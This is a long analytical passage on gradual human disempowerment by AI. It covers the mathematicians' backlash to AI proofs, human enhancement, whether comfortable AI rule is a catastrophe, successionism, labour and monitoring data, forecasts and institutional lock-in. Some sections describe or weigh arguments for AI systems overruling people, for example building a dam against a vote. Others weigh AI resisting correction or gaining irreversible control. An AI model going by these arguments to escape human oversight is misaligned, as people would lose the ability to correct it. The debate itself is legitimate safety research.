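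Two days after the release, the Association for Human Mathematics, a professional group based in the United States, said in a statement that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done" (quoted in The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*). The association rejects OpenAI's claim to have advanced the subject, calls the release a demonstration of power rather than scholarship, and urges mathematicians to stop working with the company. It also complains that the advisory group OpenAI consulted had asked AI companies not to test advanced problems on internal models, and that OpenAI ignored the request. Members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies or publish AI-generated mathematics. In its founding text, quoted in La Nación's *Más de 800 matemáticos cuestionan a OpenAI*, the association says that mathematical progress requires human expertise, which people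 develop by writing and thinking rigorously.

The association has 752 members according to the Indian Express and more than 800 according to La Nación, a small part of the profession either way. But others share its main idea. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which a working group of mathematicians issued in June 2026, says that mathematics produces understanding, clarity and judgement as well as results. In September, 25 leading mathematicians wrote in an open letter, quoted in Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*, that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

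In a well-known 1994 essay, *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the Fields medallist William Thurston argued that mathematicians succeed when they help people understand mathematics. It is therefore unfair to cite mathematicians as an example of Santoro and Monin's effect, as if they began to say that proof was never the point only after machines learned to prove theorems. But mathematicians did give prizes and jobs mainly for proofs. Peter Woit, in *Slopocalypse*, thinks OpenAI exploited this weakness, since mathematicians earn credit for solved problems even though new understanding matters more.

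The complaint that the papers are unreadable may not last, because a later model could explain its proofs very well. The argument from understanding would still hold, because nobody can understand something for someone else, any more than they can exercise for them. Someone who wants to understand prime numbers still has to do the thinking. Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, says in a statement quoted by The Next Web that he thinks about his mathematical ideas without AI.

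Scholze's reputation is secure, but a doctoral student needs new results to get a job. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics* reports that, according to the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, the release wiped out the whole research programmes of many people early in their careers. They can still enjoy mathematics as amateurs enjoy chess, but they may have lost the chance to add something that nobody knew. No rule against computer help can restore that chance once the answer is online.

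### Changing humans to keep pace

Some people would rather upgrade humans than accept being overtaken. Drugs or genetic changes might improve the brain, implants might link it to computers, or a computer might run a detailed copy of it, called an emulation. None of these is close to letting humans match AI. Current brain implants mostly restore abilities to people who have lost them. Neuralink's first patient, who is paralysed, used his implant to move a cursor. Emulation is further off. In 2024 researchers published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, but a wiring map is not yet a working copy. The fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, and a human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many.

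Implants have a limit that better engineering of the device can't remove. Let h be the share of a task that the biological brain still does, and s the factor by which the implant speeds up the rest. The person then works faster by a factor of

1/(h + (1 − h)/s).

If a person's brain does a tenth of a task and an implant does the rest 100 times as fast as the brain would, the person works about nine times as fast as before. Even an infinitely fast implant would make them only ten times as fast. To go faster, they would have to give the brain a smaller share of the task. Someone who kept pace with AI for long enough would end up leaving nearly all of their thinking to the implant.

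Whether such a person would remain human depends on what "human" means. Someone with an implant is still a member of the species, but an emulation is not, because it isn't an organism. An emulation with a woman's memories and character might still be the same person as her, if psychological continuity makes someone the same person over time. But a computer could run two copies of her, which would soon disagree with each other, and they couldn't both be the original woman. Derek Parfit concluded from such cases that continuity of memory and character matters more than strict identity. The Vatican holds that body and soul form a single nature, so on its view the copy would presumably not be her.

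By Rawls's test, an emulation with a sense of justice would have moral worth whether or not it was human. The greater danger for the woman is that the emulation might not be conscious. In that case, if the scan destroyed her brain, she would have died to make a convincing imitation, and nobody could find out whether it was conscious by asking it.

People might accept these risks because their rivals had. Suppose an accountant can keep her job only by getting an implant that all her colleagues have. Nobody would physically force her to get it, but if she has no other income, her choice isn't much freer than a worker's choice to accept dangerous conditions. If she has dividends or a basic income, she would lose the job and some status by refusing, but she could bear the loss. Secure incomes would therefore protect free choice about enhancement more than a consent form would. They wouldn't help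 a child whose parents chose enhancement before it was born, and they would do little about armies, which might enhance their officers because an enemy had.

Emulations would face harder competition. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines an economy of emulations that firms can copy as easily as other software, so wages fall to roughly the cost of running one more emulation. AI workers' pay might fall in the same way. Emulations that took evenings off would lose work to those that didn't, and an AI designed from scratch could presumably leave out any human trait that slowed it down. People who copied themselves to stay competitive might therefore have to edit out much of what they had hoped to preserve.

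Rules could protect unenhanced people, as they protect human chess. But chess organisers have only had to keep out computers that are separate from the players. They would find it much harder to rule on a player who received a memory implant after a stroke and now remembers openings better than she did before the stroke.

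## Whether a comfortable world without human control is a catastrophe

People who never enhance themselves might still live very well among machines far more capable than they are. Suppose AI systems have run the world for a century. Almost everyone reaches 120 in good health, nobody is poor, and people choose their own partners, religions and hobbies. The systems listen patiently to complaints, but no vote, strike or revolt could overrule them. When the people of one valley vote nine to one against a dam, the systems explain their reasons, build it anyway and give every family a better house on higher ground. The dam later saves thousands of lives downstream.

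Some people see little wrong with a comfortable world that humans don't control. A commenter on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* complains that "disempowerment" can describe both a world where humans receive less than 1% of the income but live well and one where they live in permanent poverty and oppression. The commenter thinks the first is acceptable and more likely.

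### Control that most people never had

*Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* (2025) argues that people would lose little because most of them have almost no control today. One vote hardly ever decides an election, somebody similar takes the job when a worker quits, and nobody asked people whether they wanted smartphones or social media. Yet the typical person is reasonably happy, and may not care if machines replace human officials and ignore them just as much.

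This is true of individuals, but people can have power together that none of them has alone. An electorate of 40 million can remove a government, though no single voter can, so ministers have to treat voters with some care. In the valley, even nine-tenths of the votes together achieved nothing. People might hardly notice that they had lost a power they only held jointly. How bad that loss is depends on what the power is good for.

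### Control as protection

Having control can keep people safe. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no democracy with a reasonably free press has ever had a major famine, largely because governments that let voters starve lose elections.

This argument concerns how long people in the comfortable world would stay well. It can't show that anything is wrong with that world while it lasts, because by assumption its people are well. Suppose a human government has a 10% chance of turning bad in any decade, but people who have a bad one have a 50% chance of getting rid of it in the next. In the long run, they live under bad government about a sixth of the time. Suppose AI rule has only a 2% chance of turning bad in any decade, but nobody can put it right afterward. After about a century it is more likely to be bad than the human government is, and after a thousand years the chance is 87%. If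 the chance per decade were one in 10,000, the chance of bad AI rule after a thousand years would be only 1%. The comparison makes human government look better than it is, because it leaves out the irreversible harm that humans could also do, for example in a nuclear war. But it shows that people would have to be extremely sure of an AI before giving up the power to correct it.

People with a veto over an AI also make mistakes. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a pseudonymous blogger's essay for the research organisation Forethought, compares human control over a much wiser AI to letting a beginner veto the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves. The beginner would mostly veto good moves. A veto used only when Carlsen seemed to be losing on purpose would do much less harm, although a beginner may mistake a brilliant sacrifice for a blunder.

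### Self-government for its own sake

If the AI were certain to treat people well forever, they would not need control to protect themselves. Anyone who still minded losing it would have to think it valuable in itself. Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), seems to support that view. The machine would give people any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. Nozick thought people had good reason to refuse, because they want to do things and not just feel as if they had done them.

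The comparison with Nozick's experience machine misleads if it suggests that people in the comfortable world live in an illusion. Their friends and children are real, and someone who climbs a mountain there has climbed it. At most, Nozick shows that pleasant experience isn't the only thing that matters, not that governing matters too. People may also refuse the machine because they are attached to the life they know. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along, roughly half chose to stay. The machine is a better comparison for the country with the pointless elections, because voters there may believe they are choosing its direction, while the people of the valley know that their vote didn't count.

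People in such a world would still govern their own lives, and many people care more about choosing a partner or a religion than about choosing a government. Bentham's Bulldog finds it plausible that democratic participation matters only for its results. He points out that few people object to denying children the vote, and few think voters who know nothing about cancer should help decide which treatments to develop.

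These examples are weaker than they look. Children are denied the vote only until they grow up. Researchers can find out which drug shrinks a tumour, but they can't tell a patient whether six more months of life are worth a year of sickness, so patients may refuse treatment. The dam raises questions of both fact and value, because the systems have more information about floods but the residents are the ones who have to give up the valley.

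Anti-colonial movements demanded independence, not just better administration, which suggests that many people value collective self-government. But colonial governments often ruled badly, so it is hard to tell from history whether people would reject a foreign government that ruled well. If self-government is one good among many, losing it makes the world worse, but long and healthy lives might more than make up for the loss.

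### Living at another's mercy

Republican philosophers, named for the Roman republic and not a modern party, object to anyone having the power to interfere at will in other people's choices, even if nobody ever uses it. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, explains that the Romans considered a slave unfree however much latitude the master allowed. On Pettit's definition, someone interferes with a choice by removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it or credibly threatening to do so. They dominate the chooser if they can interfere more or less at will. A boss who could fire a worker for her political opinions, but lets her speak freely, still dominates her because she speaks only with the boss's permission.

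Pettit is most concerned with basic liberties, such as choosing where to live and whom to associate with. He considers people secure enough in these liberties if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

Sparrow (2023) applies this to AI in *Friendly AI will still be our master*. He argues that a superintelligent system that interfered only for people's good would be a benevolent dictator. Citizens can accept a government's power because they can contest its decisions and, in the last resort, overthrow it, but nobody could overthrow such a system. A guarantee that it would never want to harm people would not be enough for Sparrow, because it could still harm them if it did want to. People would be free only if the system were incapable of turning against them. He doubts anyone could ensure this and thinks trying would be dangerous, because the system's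 fixed idea of people's interests might be wrong.

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) replies that by the same reasoning people should hope God doesn't exist, since nobody could overthrow God either. Luck thinks people should want to be "optimally" free, which leaves room for someone to overrule them for the right reasons. He imagines humans so corrupted by luxury that they decide to attack any alien civilisation that might one day threaten them, and thinks it would be better if their AI could stop them. Luck also cites Anca Gheaus's argument that parents need power over their children that the children can't control, because removing it would deprive the children of care and intimacy.

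Luck's examples show that domination is sometimes justified, but it can still be a loss. A murderer who is rightly imprisoned still loses his freedom. The people of the valley are adults who weren't planning to attack anyone. Luck himself isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler, and its subjects couldn't remove it if it wasn't.

Pettit's paper is a reply to Niko Kolodny, who thinks the deeper wrong is being another person's inferior, and that only individual human beings can be superiors or inferiors in this sense. If Kolodny is right, the people of the valley may have less to resent than they would under a human lord, because they are all equally subject to the machines and nobody ranks above anybody else. Many people would rather obey a traffic light than a neighbour. But Kolodny's view offers this comfort only if no human controls the machines. If a company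 can change the systems' instructions, the people of the valley are subject to its directors.

Domination also comes in degrees. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that AI already subjects its users to domination. If so, domination alone can't make a future catastrophic. The comfortable world would differ from the present in how much of life the domination covered and whether anybody could end it.

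### What pets show

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Sparrow treats this as a description of slavery. But Luck quotes Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak as saying that people would want to be "the family pet" and have someone take care of them all the time.

The comparison with pets makes the comfortable world look worse than it is in some ways, because owners neuter their pets, take them from their mothers and decide when they die, and the systems in the valley do none of this. It also makes that world look better than it is, because a dog could never have governed a country and doesn't know what it is missing.

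Over many generations, people have changed their pets through breeding. Pugs struggle to breathe because their owners liked flat faces, and dogs are friendly partly because people bred the friendly ones. AI systems that looked after people for centuries could similarly change what people wanted, through the schools and stories the systems provided, until nobody minded having no control. People's contentment would then be poor evidence that they had lost nothing.

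### Lost potential and the case for handing over

Ord's idea of lost potential includes everything humanity might have achieved. The comfortable world doesn't obviously fit his description of a dystopia with little or no value, because people in it live good lives. It could still be an existential catastrophe if humanity would otherwise have done vastly better. But if AI would use the future better than people would, the same reasoning favours giving up control.

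In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that it could be "a grave mistake" not to hand control to AI that really serves people's interests. He calls humans selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and compares keeping them in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. Better-motivated and more capable AI could even increase people's effective control, much as a passenger with a good driver is more likely to get where she wants to go.

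Bentham's Bulldog expects AI to surpass people in virtue, intelligence and speed. Practically every past society did things that now look monstrous, so present societies probably do too. Good advice may not stop them, since people who become convinced that eating meat is wrong seldom change their diet. He thinks people would also ignore an AI that told them to take the suffering of wild animals seriously. Most future conscious beings may be digital, and people might mistreat them on an enormous scale. He guesses that a future following a compromise between reasonable moral theories would be worth less than a tenth of the best possible one. If people stay in charge, he expects the future to follow no particular moral values and guesses that it would be worth less than a tenth of the compromise future.

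The conclusion depends heavily on these guesses. If a human-run future is worth 1% of the best one, and handing control to AI leads either to the best future or to nothing, then handing over control is the better bet if its chance of success exceeds 1%. If a human-run future is worth half of the best one, the chance would have to exceed 50%. Failure could also be worse than nothing, for example if the AI filled the galaxy with suffering. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate any of these numbers.

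Before people hand control to AI systems, Bentham's Bulldog wants strong evidence that the systems aren't scheming, a record of good decisions in smaller matters such as running a company, stable preferences that still respond to argument, and great skill at philosophy. He doesn't propose acting on a 1% chance. Several companies' systems might have to agree on a plan, so that no developer could impose its own values. As a compromise, people could keep control of the solar system while AI decided what to do with the rest of the universe.

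An AI system's philosophical skill would be very hard to verify. If it recommended something that horrified people, they couldn't easily tell whether it had made a moral discovery or its training was faulty. Bentham's Bulldog suggests surveying professional philosophers on whether AI does philosophy better than the best humans, but philosophers disagree about the answers to philosophical questions.

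He also wants an early handover to be reversible, through a legal process like a constitutional convention. But he favours a handover partly because AI would do things that people oppose. If people could take power back whenever they objected strongly enough, they would do so in the cases that concern him most, and if they couldn't, the handover wouldn't be reversible.

### What happened to the aristocrats

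In a January 2025 comment on the Effective Altruism Forum about Kulveit and colleagues' paper, Matthew Barnett argues that peaceful disempowerment could be good from an impartial point of view. Few people regret the decline of Europe's aristocrats, since they didn't necessarily become worse off and most other people gained. AI systems may also have interests that count, and Barnett thinks they should be free to pursue their own goals peacefully, as children are when they grow up. Humans could live off their property, protected by law. Each person already relies on that protection, since everyone else together could easily overpower them.

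*Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* argues that people could live very well on a tiny share of the future's resources. Even a billionth of the stars in the observable universe would equal hundreds of galaxies. Rich countries already spend about 30% of their income on welfare, so some generosity from a far richer AI civilisation isn't absurd. But the essay accepts that people could end up with nothing if one badly aligned system controlled everything, or if AI systems competed fiercely for resources.

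The aristocrats mainly lost power over other people. They remained citizens, and in democracies they eventually had the same vote as everyone else. In the comfortable world, people would lose power over themselves too. A closer parallel to the aristocrats' situation would be a country in which humans and AI systems were citizens with equal rights, although human votes might count for little if the systems could copy themselves. Laws made for everyone also protected aristocrats because they needed the same food and air as the people who replaced them, whereas AI systems may not have those needs.

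The aristocrats' fate also varied by country. English landowners mostly lost their dominance slowly and under the law, while Russian nobles lost their estates in 1917 and many lost their lives. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, uses even the English case as a warning in a podcast interview summarised on the EA Forum. Despite their political connections, the English aristocrats gained little of the new wealth.

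### Letting AI inherit the future

Successionism is the view that AI may rightly inherit the future from humanity. *A case against successionism for galaxy brain gavin* distinguishes a strong version, which accepts the destruction of human civilisation, from a weak one, which accepts AI dominance as long as humans survive. The weak version allows a comfortable world without human control.

Sutton (2026), in *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk by a pioneer of machine learning, suggests that AI is the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe, which people should embrace "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". In a 2025 interview with Patel, he gave four reasons to expect succession. Nobody speaks for humanity as a whole, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will end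 up with the most power. He has also argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*

Daniel Faggella, who hosts a podcast about what should come after humanity, wants people to define and create a "worthy successor". Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports on a symposium he organised in New York. He told the audience that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe, a flame that humanity is carrying for now. He suggested that if AI could spread it much further and experience forms of bliss that humans can't imagine, people should let it. A researcher from a major AI company told Vox that it would be fine if humans didn't survive, because the human spirit would live on in systems trained on human writing.

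Sutton's four reasons support a prediction that succession is inevitable, but an inevitable event, such as death, can still be unwelcome. Faggella does offer a reason to welcome succession, but it depends on AI having experiences that matter morally, or at least aims worth pursuing. Nobody knows whether any AI system is conscious. If Faggella's followers handed the world to AI that lacked these qualities, they would end what they meant to preserve.

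If AI is conscious, that is a reason to care about AI lives, but not in itself a reason to end human ones. *Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* suggests that one giant computer could run billions of human minds as a hobby. Strong successionism must therefore also assume that other uses of humanity's resources would do enough good to justify taking them. Few people would accept that argument for killing an elderly neighbour to build flats on her garden.

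Another objection to successionism, made in Vox, is that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. This answers vague appeals to the cosmos, but a conscious AI's life could also be valuable to the AI. *Why I am not a successionist* argues from attachment, favoring a future for humanity's own descendants even if AI would produce more total well-being. Most parents feel something similar about their children, although people have often used the same feeling to excuse cruelty to strangers. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that such ideas spread because they ease people's discomfort about replacing humanity. This could explain why successionism appeals to people who build AI, but it doesn't show that successionism is wrong.

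*Alignment and succession* points out that declining to judge between human and AI values does not avoid the problem. If everyone should pursue their own desires, researchers will build powerful AI because they want to, and the AI may then take over because it wants to.

### Consent, a way back and AI lives

The people of the valley would have less to complain about if they had chosen their rulers. If every adult had voted for AI government after a long and honest debate, it would be more like hiring a guardian than being conquered. But their grandchildren would be born under a government they hadn't chosen and couldn't dismiss. Everyone is born under laws they didn't choose, but citizens of a democracy can change theirs. Consent is therefore worth most if people can renew or withdraw it, for example by voting every 20 years on whether to continue.

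If the systems would really step down when voted out, and people still knew how to govern, AI rule would be a form of delegation. The dam would still anger the residents, but republicans would have much less to object to. If people could not end AI rule, even a unanimous vote to accept it would help only the generation that cast it.

| | People can take power back | People can't take power back |
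|---|---|---|
| AI lives don't count | Delegation on a very large scale | Humanity has lost self-government for good, and only people's own comfort makes up for it |
| AI lives count | The AI systems live at people's mercy | Humanity has lost self-government for good, but the systems may have gained more |

The worst case for humanity is in the top right of the table. Whether it is a catastrophe depends on how much better people could have done for themselves, and on whether comfort can make up for permanent dependence. Someone who values only pleasant experience would say nothing is missing, while a strict republican would say everyone there is a slave.

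If AI lives count, keeping a way for people to take back control would wrong the AI systems. People who could switch off or edit conscious systems at will would dominate them, so Pettit's argument would support the systems. Sparrow sees a deep tension between AI's freedom and humanity's, and concludes that people should rethink AI research altogether if it could really lead to superintelligence. If people built such systems anyway, a constitution could in principle stop either side from interfering with the other at will. But it would protect people only if the systems couldn't set it aside as easily as they set aside the vote on the dam.

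## How likely these scenarios are and when to act

Someone could believe that losing control to AI would be a catastrophe, however comfortable life became, and still reasonably decide to work on preventing pandemics instead. The case for prioritizing disempowerment holds only if the loss of control is fairly likely, very bad and hard to reverse, too few people are working to prevent it, and work done now would reduce the danger.

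80,000 Hours wants more people to work on gradual disempowerment, but it calls its guide to the problem "exploratory" and considers two of these links weak. The organization is very unsure how likely the scenarios are, partly because they are hard to separate from the risk of power-seeking AI. It also doesn't know which interventions would work best, so it mainly recommends more research. It gives four reasons the problem may be less pressing. If people avoid the other dangers, advanced AI may help them deal with this one. AI that isn't scheming against people may be very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. There may be no good solutions, and losing control might not be a catastrophe.

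None of these objections is that the problem already gets enough attention. In *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, the blogger jesswhittles suspects that people who worry about extreme risks think of jobs as somebody else's subject. But labour economists and scholars of democracy already study parts of the problem under other names, so it may be less neglected than it looks.

The weakly supported steps in the argument matter because the estimates for each step are multiplied together. Someone who puts the chance of a permanent loss of control at 10%, and thinks early work could remove a hundredth of that risk, would expect the work to lower the chance of catastrophe by one in a thousand. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1%, and thinks early work could remove a thousandth of it, would expect a reduction of one in a million. Current evidence doesn't rule out either estimate.

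### What the latest figures measure

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that the US labour share fell to 53.0% of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. The figure is preliminary and covers businesses outside farming, which produce about three-quarters of GDP. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) reported 52.9% for the second quarter, which the Bureau must since have revised upwards, so a single quarter's record means little. The share has fallen over the long term, but much of that decline comes from weaker unions and from factories moving abroad. Workers are also still earning more, with hourly pay up 1.0% after inflation over the past year, while output per hour rose by 2.1%.

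*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study of American payroll records by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and his colleagues at Stanford University, revised in August 2026, provides the best-known evidence that AI is affecting jobs. The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds* (2026) reports that among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by 10% in the rest. This left the exposed jobs 19% behind the others, up from 13% a year earlier, though nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the other jobs. Employers mostly hired fewer beginners rather than cutting their pay. Among workers of all ages, exposed jobs did about as well as others.

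The gap remains when the researchers leave out technology companies, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, so AI is a plausible cause. But according to InfoCom's *Stanford* (2026), the gap narrows when the researchers account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI was widespread, and national surveys show smaller differences. The researchers call the results descriptive, not causal.

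*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without a degree. Including people who had stopped looking for work but still wanted a job didn't change this. The result is compatible with falling employment in jobs exposed to AI, because a graduate who would once have become a programmer may now be teaching instead of unemployed.

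Some software companies use AI especially heavily. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, makes 4.5% of the public changes on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says many companies and teams now have AI write nearly all their code. But they still need engineers, they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether the software's users are any better off.

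AI companies also use AI to develop AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. It didn't work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. The company based its ratings on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) notes that companies have no standard method for such measurements and that having AI rate AI's work is risky. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up its own development. Outsiders therefore depend on what the companies choose to publish.

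Anthropic's monitoring figures come closest to measuring control. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time. Automated monitors checked every action and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, of which only about 50 reached a human. Since the monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, people saw roughly one in every one to two million through this process. That may be enough if the monitors are good, but outsiders would need to know how many serious cases the monitors miss to judge that.

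People could lose control without any of the headline figures changing, as the table illustrates.

| Measure | What it tracks | How people could lose control anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share | How income divides between work and ownership | Officials keep their salaries but sign whatever an AI system proposes |
| Young people's employment in exposed jobs | Where employers hire beginners | Experienced managers keep their jobs and stop checking the AI's work |
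| Code written by AI | How much software AI produces | People write the code, but AI decides what they should build |
| Research led by AI | How much of each task AI does under supervision | Supervisors understand less each year of what they approve |

The figures could also change a great deal without any loss of control. If AI did nearly all of a laboratory's research but the staff could still judge the results and redirect the work, they would remain in control, like the passenger in the driverless taxi.

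### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people can and should stay in control of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed economies but remained tools. They distinguish three stages, which are inventing a method, turning it into products, and the slowest, getting people to use those products well.

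In the conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan compares the adoption of AI to the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners first replaced it with an electric engine, which didn't work as they had hoped. They took about 40 years to learn that they could send electricity wherever they needed it, and so could rearrange the building around an assembly line and train workers differently. Narayanan expects AI to need decades of similar reorganisation, which he says has not really started even in software.

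Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people will keep control as AI spreads. This matters more than their point that change will be slow, which does little to answer gradual disempowerment, since that is slow by definition. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. Narayanan thinks AI will take over anything people can specify clearly enough to call a task, while people do the essential work between tasks, which nobody can specify. In his view, people don't need to check everything, as long as they can step in at enough points and keep investing in their understanding of AI.

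This human work resembles the bottleneck tasks that keep wages up in economic models, but workers can be indispensable without being in control. For example, an engineer who joins two pieces of AI-written software without understanding either may be essential to the project and still have no effective authority over it.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome, give no probabilities, and say they don't know what would come after the world they describe. Narayanan makes an exception for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. He thinks human control could break down if that process ran without people, and that the process is a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses.

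Some of the 2026 evidence supports them. American output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, faster than in the previous business cycle but equal to the average since 1947. Graduate unemployment has not jumped, which also supports them.

The rise in AI-led research at Anthropic is harder to reconcile with their view. If the odds of Claude leading a piece of work grew as much in the next six months as in the last six, it would lead more than 90% of the work by February 2027. This extrapolates from only two data points, and Narayanan predicts that even fully automating tasks wouldn't cause a sudden change. If Anthropic's researchers found that they had nothing useful left to do between the automated tasks, that would be strong evidence against his view.

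Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, doubts that AI self-improvement will sustain itself. He estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. On a simple reading, this means that each gain in ability causes a further gain a tenth to a fifth as large, making the total 11% to 25% larger than the first gain alone. Naam adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be making the same mistake.

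The blogger who published Naam's essay thinks AI will soon surpass people at most or all things, with or without an intelligence explosion. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, similarly separates AI's direction from the speed and scale of the change. Gradual disempowerment requires only that AI eventually become better and cheaper than people at nearly everything, however long that takes.

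### What forecasters have and haven't estimated

It is hard to tell from expert surveys how likely disempowerment is, because they tend to combine it with extinction. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. A researcher who considered extinction impossible and disempowerment fairly likely could have given the same answer as one who believed the opposite.

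Other forecasts leave out scenarios in which people stay well off but lose power. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published a debate between 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was about 0.1%. Only extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovered counted as a catastrophe, so a rich country where elections no longer mattered wouldn't have qualified. When the question covered the next thousand years and a broader set of terrible outcomes, the worried group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. The two groups seem to have disagreed much more about the coming decades than about the distant future.

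The researchers in Grace's survey also expected full automation to come late. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines could take over every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the 69-year difference mostly shows how sensitive such forecasts are to wording. In a similar survey one year earlier, the dates were 2060 and 2164. Three years of rapid progress have followed, so these dates are a weak reason to relax.

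The remaining estimates are personal judgments. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson guesses that everyone losing control to aligned AI is one-tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. If someone put those two risks at 10% each, his guess would imply a 1% chance, which is still high for a permanent catastrophe. Jay Chooi, whose company Robocurve tracks progress in robotics, told CBS News that gradual disempowerment is at the top of his list of worries, but the CBS report gives no probability.

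In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor called probabilities of existential risk from AI too unreliable to inform policy. That is a fair objection to basing a law on a figure such as 1%, and it applies equally to rejecting a law on the assumption that the figure is zero.

### Whether a slow problem can wait

Davidson thinks people should leave most work on gradual disempowerment until later. By the time an AI takeover or a coup became apparent, it might be too late to stop it, and whoever was behind it would fight back. But a gradual loss of control would take years. People would understand the problem much better once it began, and could use powerful AI to help solve it, provided the AI wasn't sabotaging them. They would also have a strong reason to act if everyone was losing out.

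Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that by the time people saw the need to respond, they would no longer be able to. Governments already attend to visible emergencies more than to slow decline, and AI systems that promote whatever attracts attention would make this worse. Each emergency would take money and analysts away from longer-term work. Economists who might have spotted the decline would leave because they were never allowed to finish their forecasts. Once few of them remained, rebuilding their departments would cost more than any government was willing to pay. By then, the values built into the AI systems might also be out of date, with nobody left who could revise them.

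In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls below the point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with ordinary safeguards such as formal ways to contest AI decisions. These numbers aren't forecasts, because they come from equations he chose, not from data about real institutions. They show what follows if lost expertise is too expensive to rebuild, which is the assumption that most needs testing. The evidence on skill loss among doctors is mixed so far.

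The board on which AI directors replaced people one at a time illustrates another part of the reply to Davidson, because the appointment that ended the human majority looked like the ones before it. Davidson could answer that an AI adviser would have warned people that they were about to lose their majority. But people would then depend on AI to tell them whether they depended on it too much, and they would still need enough leverage to act on the warning.

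The choice depends on how quickly the opportunity to act might disappear. Suppose a government that acts now has a 30% chance of choosing measures that work, while one that waits ten years and learns more has an 80% chance if it can still act. If q is the chance that it no longer can, waiting is better when

(1 − q) × 0.8 > 0.3,

which means when q is below 62.5%. Davidson could therefore be right to wait even if there was a substantial risk of being too late.

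A government can also act now and try again later if the first attempt fails. If q is 25%, this succeeds 72% of the time, compared with 60% for waiting, as long as the first attempt does no harm. That condition favours early measures that are cheap and easy to undo, such as keeping some staff in practice without AI. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures meant for superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

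### Making an institution permanent

Waiting is most dangerous if a bad arrangement could last forever. Institutions have always changed eventually, because their leaders die, successors want something else, or rivals defeat them. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that AGI could remove these causes of change.

An institution could first preserve its goals exactly by storing them digitally in several places and regularly replacing any copy that differed from the majority. If each of five copies independently has a 1% chance of an error in a particular passage before the next check, the chance that at least three have an error there is about one in 100,000.

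A written goal needs interpreting, and over the centuries judges can change what a constitution means without changing its text. To prevent this, an institution could store AI systems that understood its original goals and restart them, unchanged, whenever a new question came up. It could also replace its officials and soldiers with AI systems that would never age, rebel or develop different goals. With no stronger rival, such an institution might last for millions of years or more.

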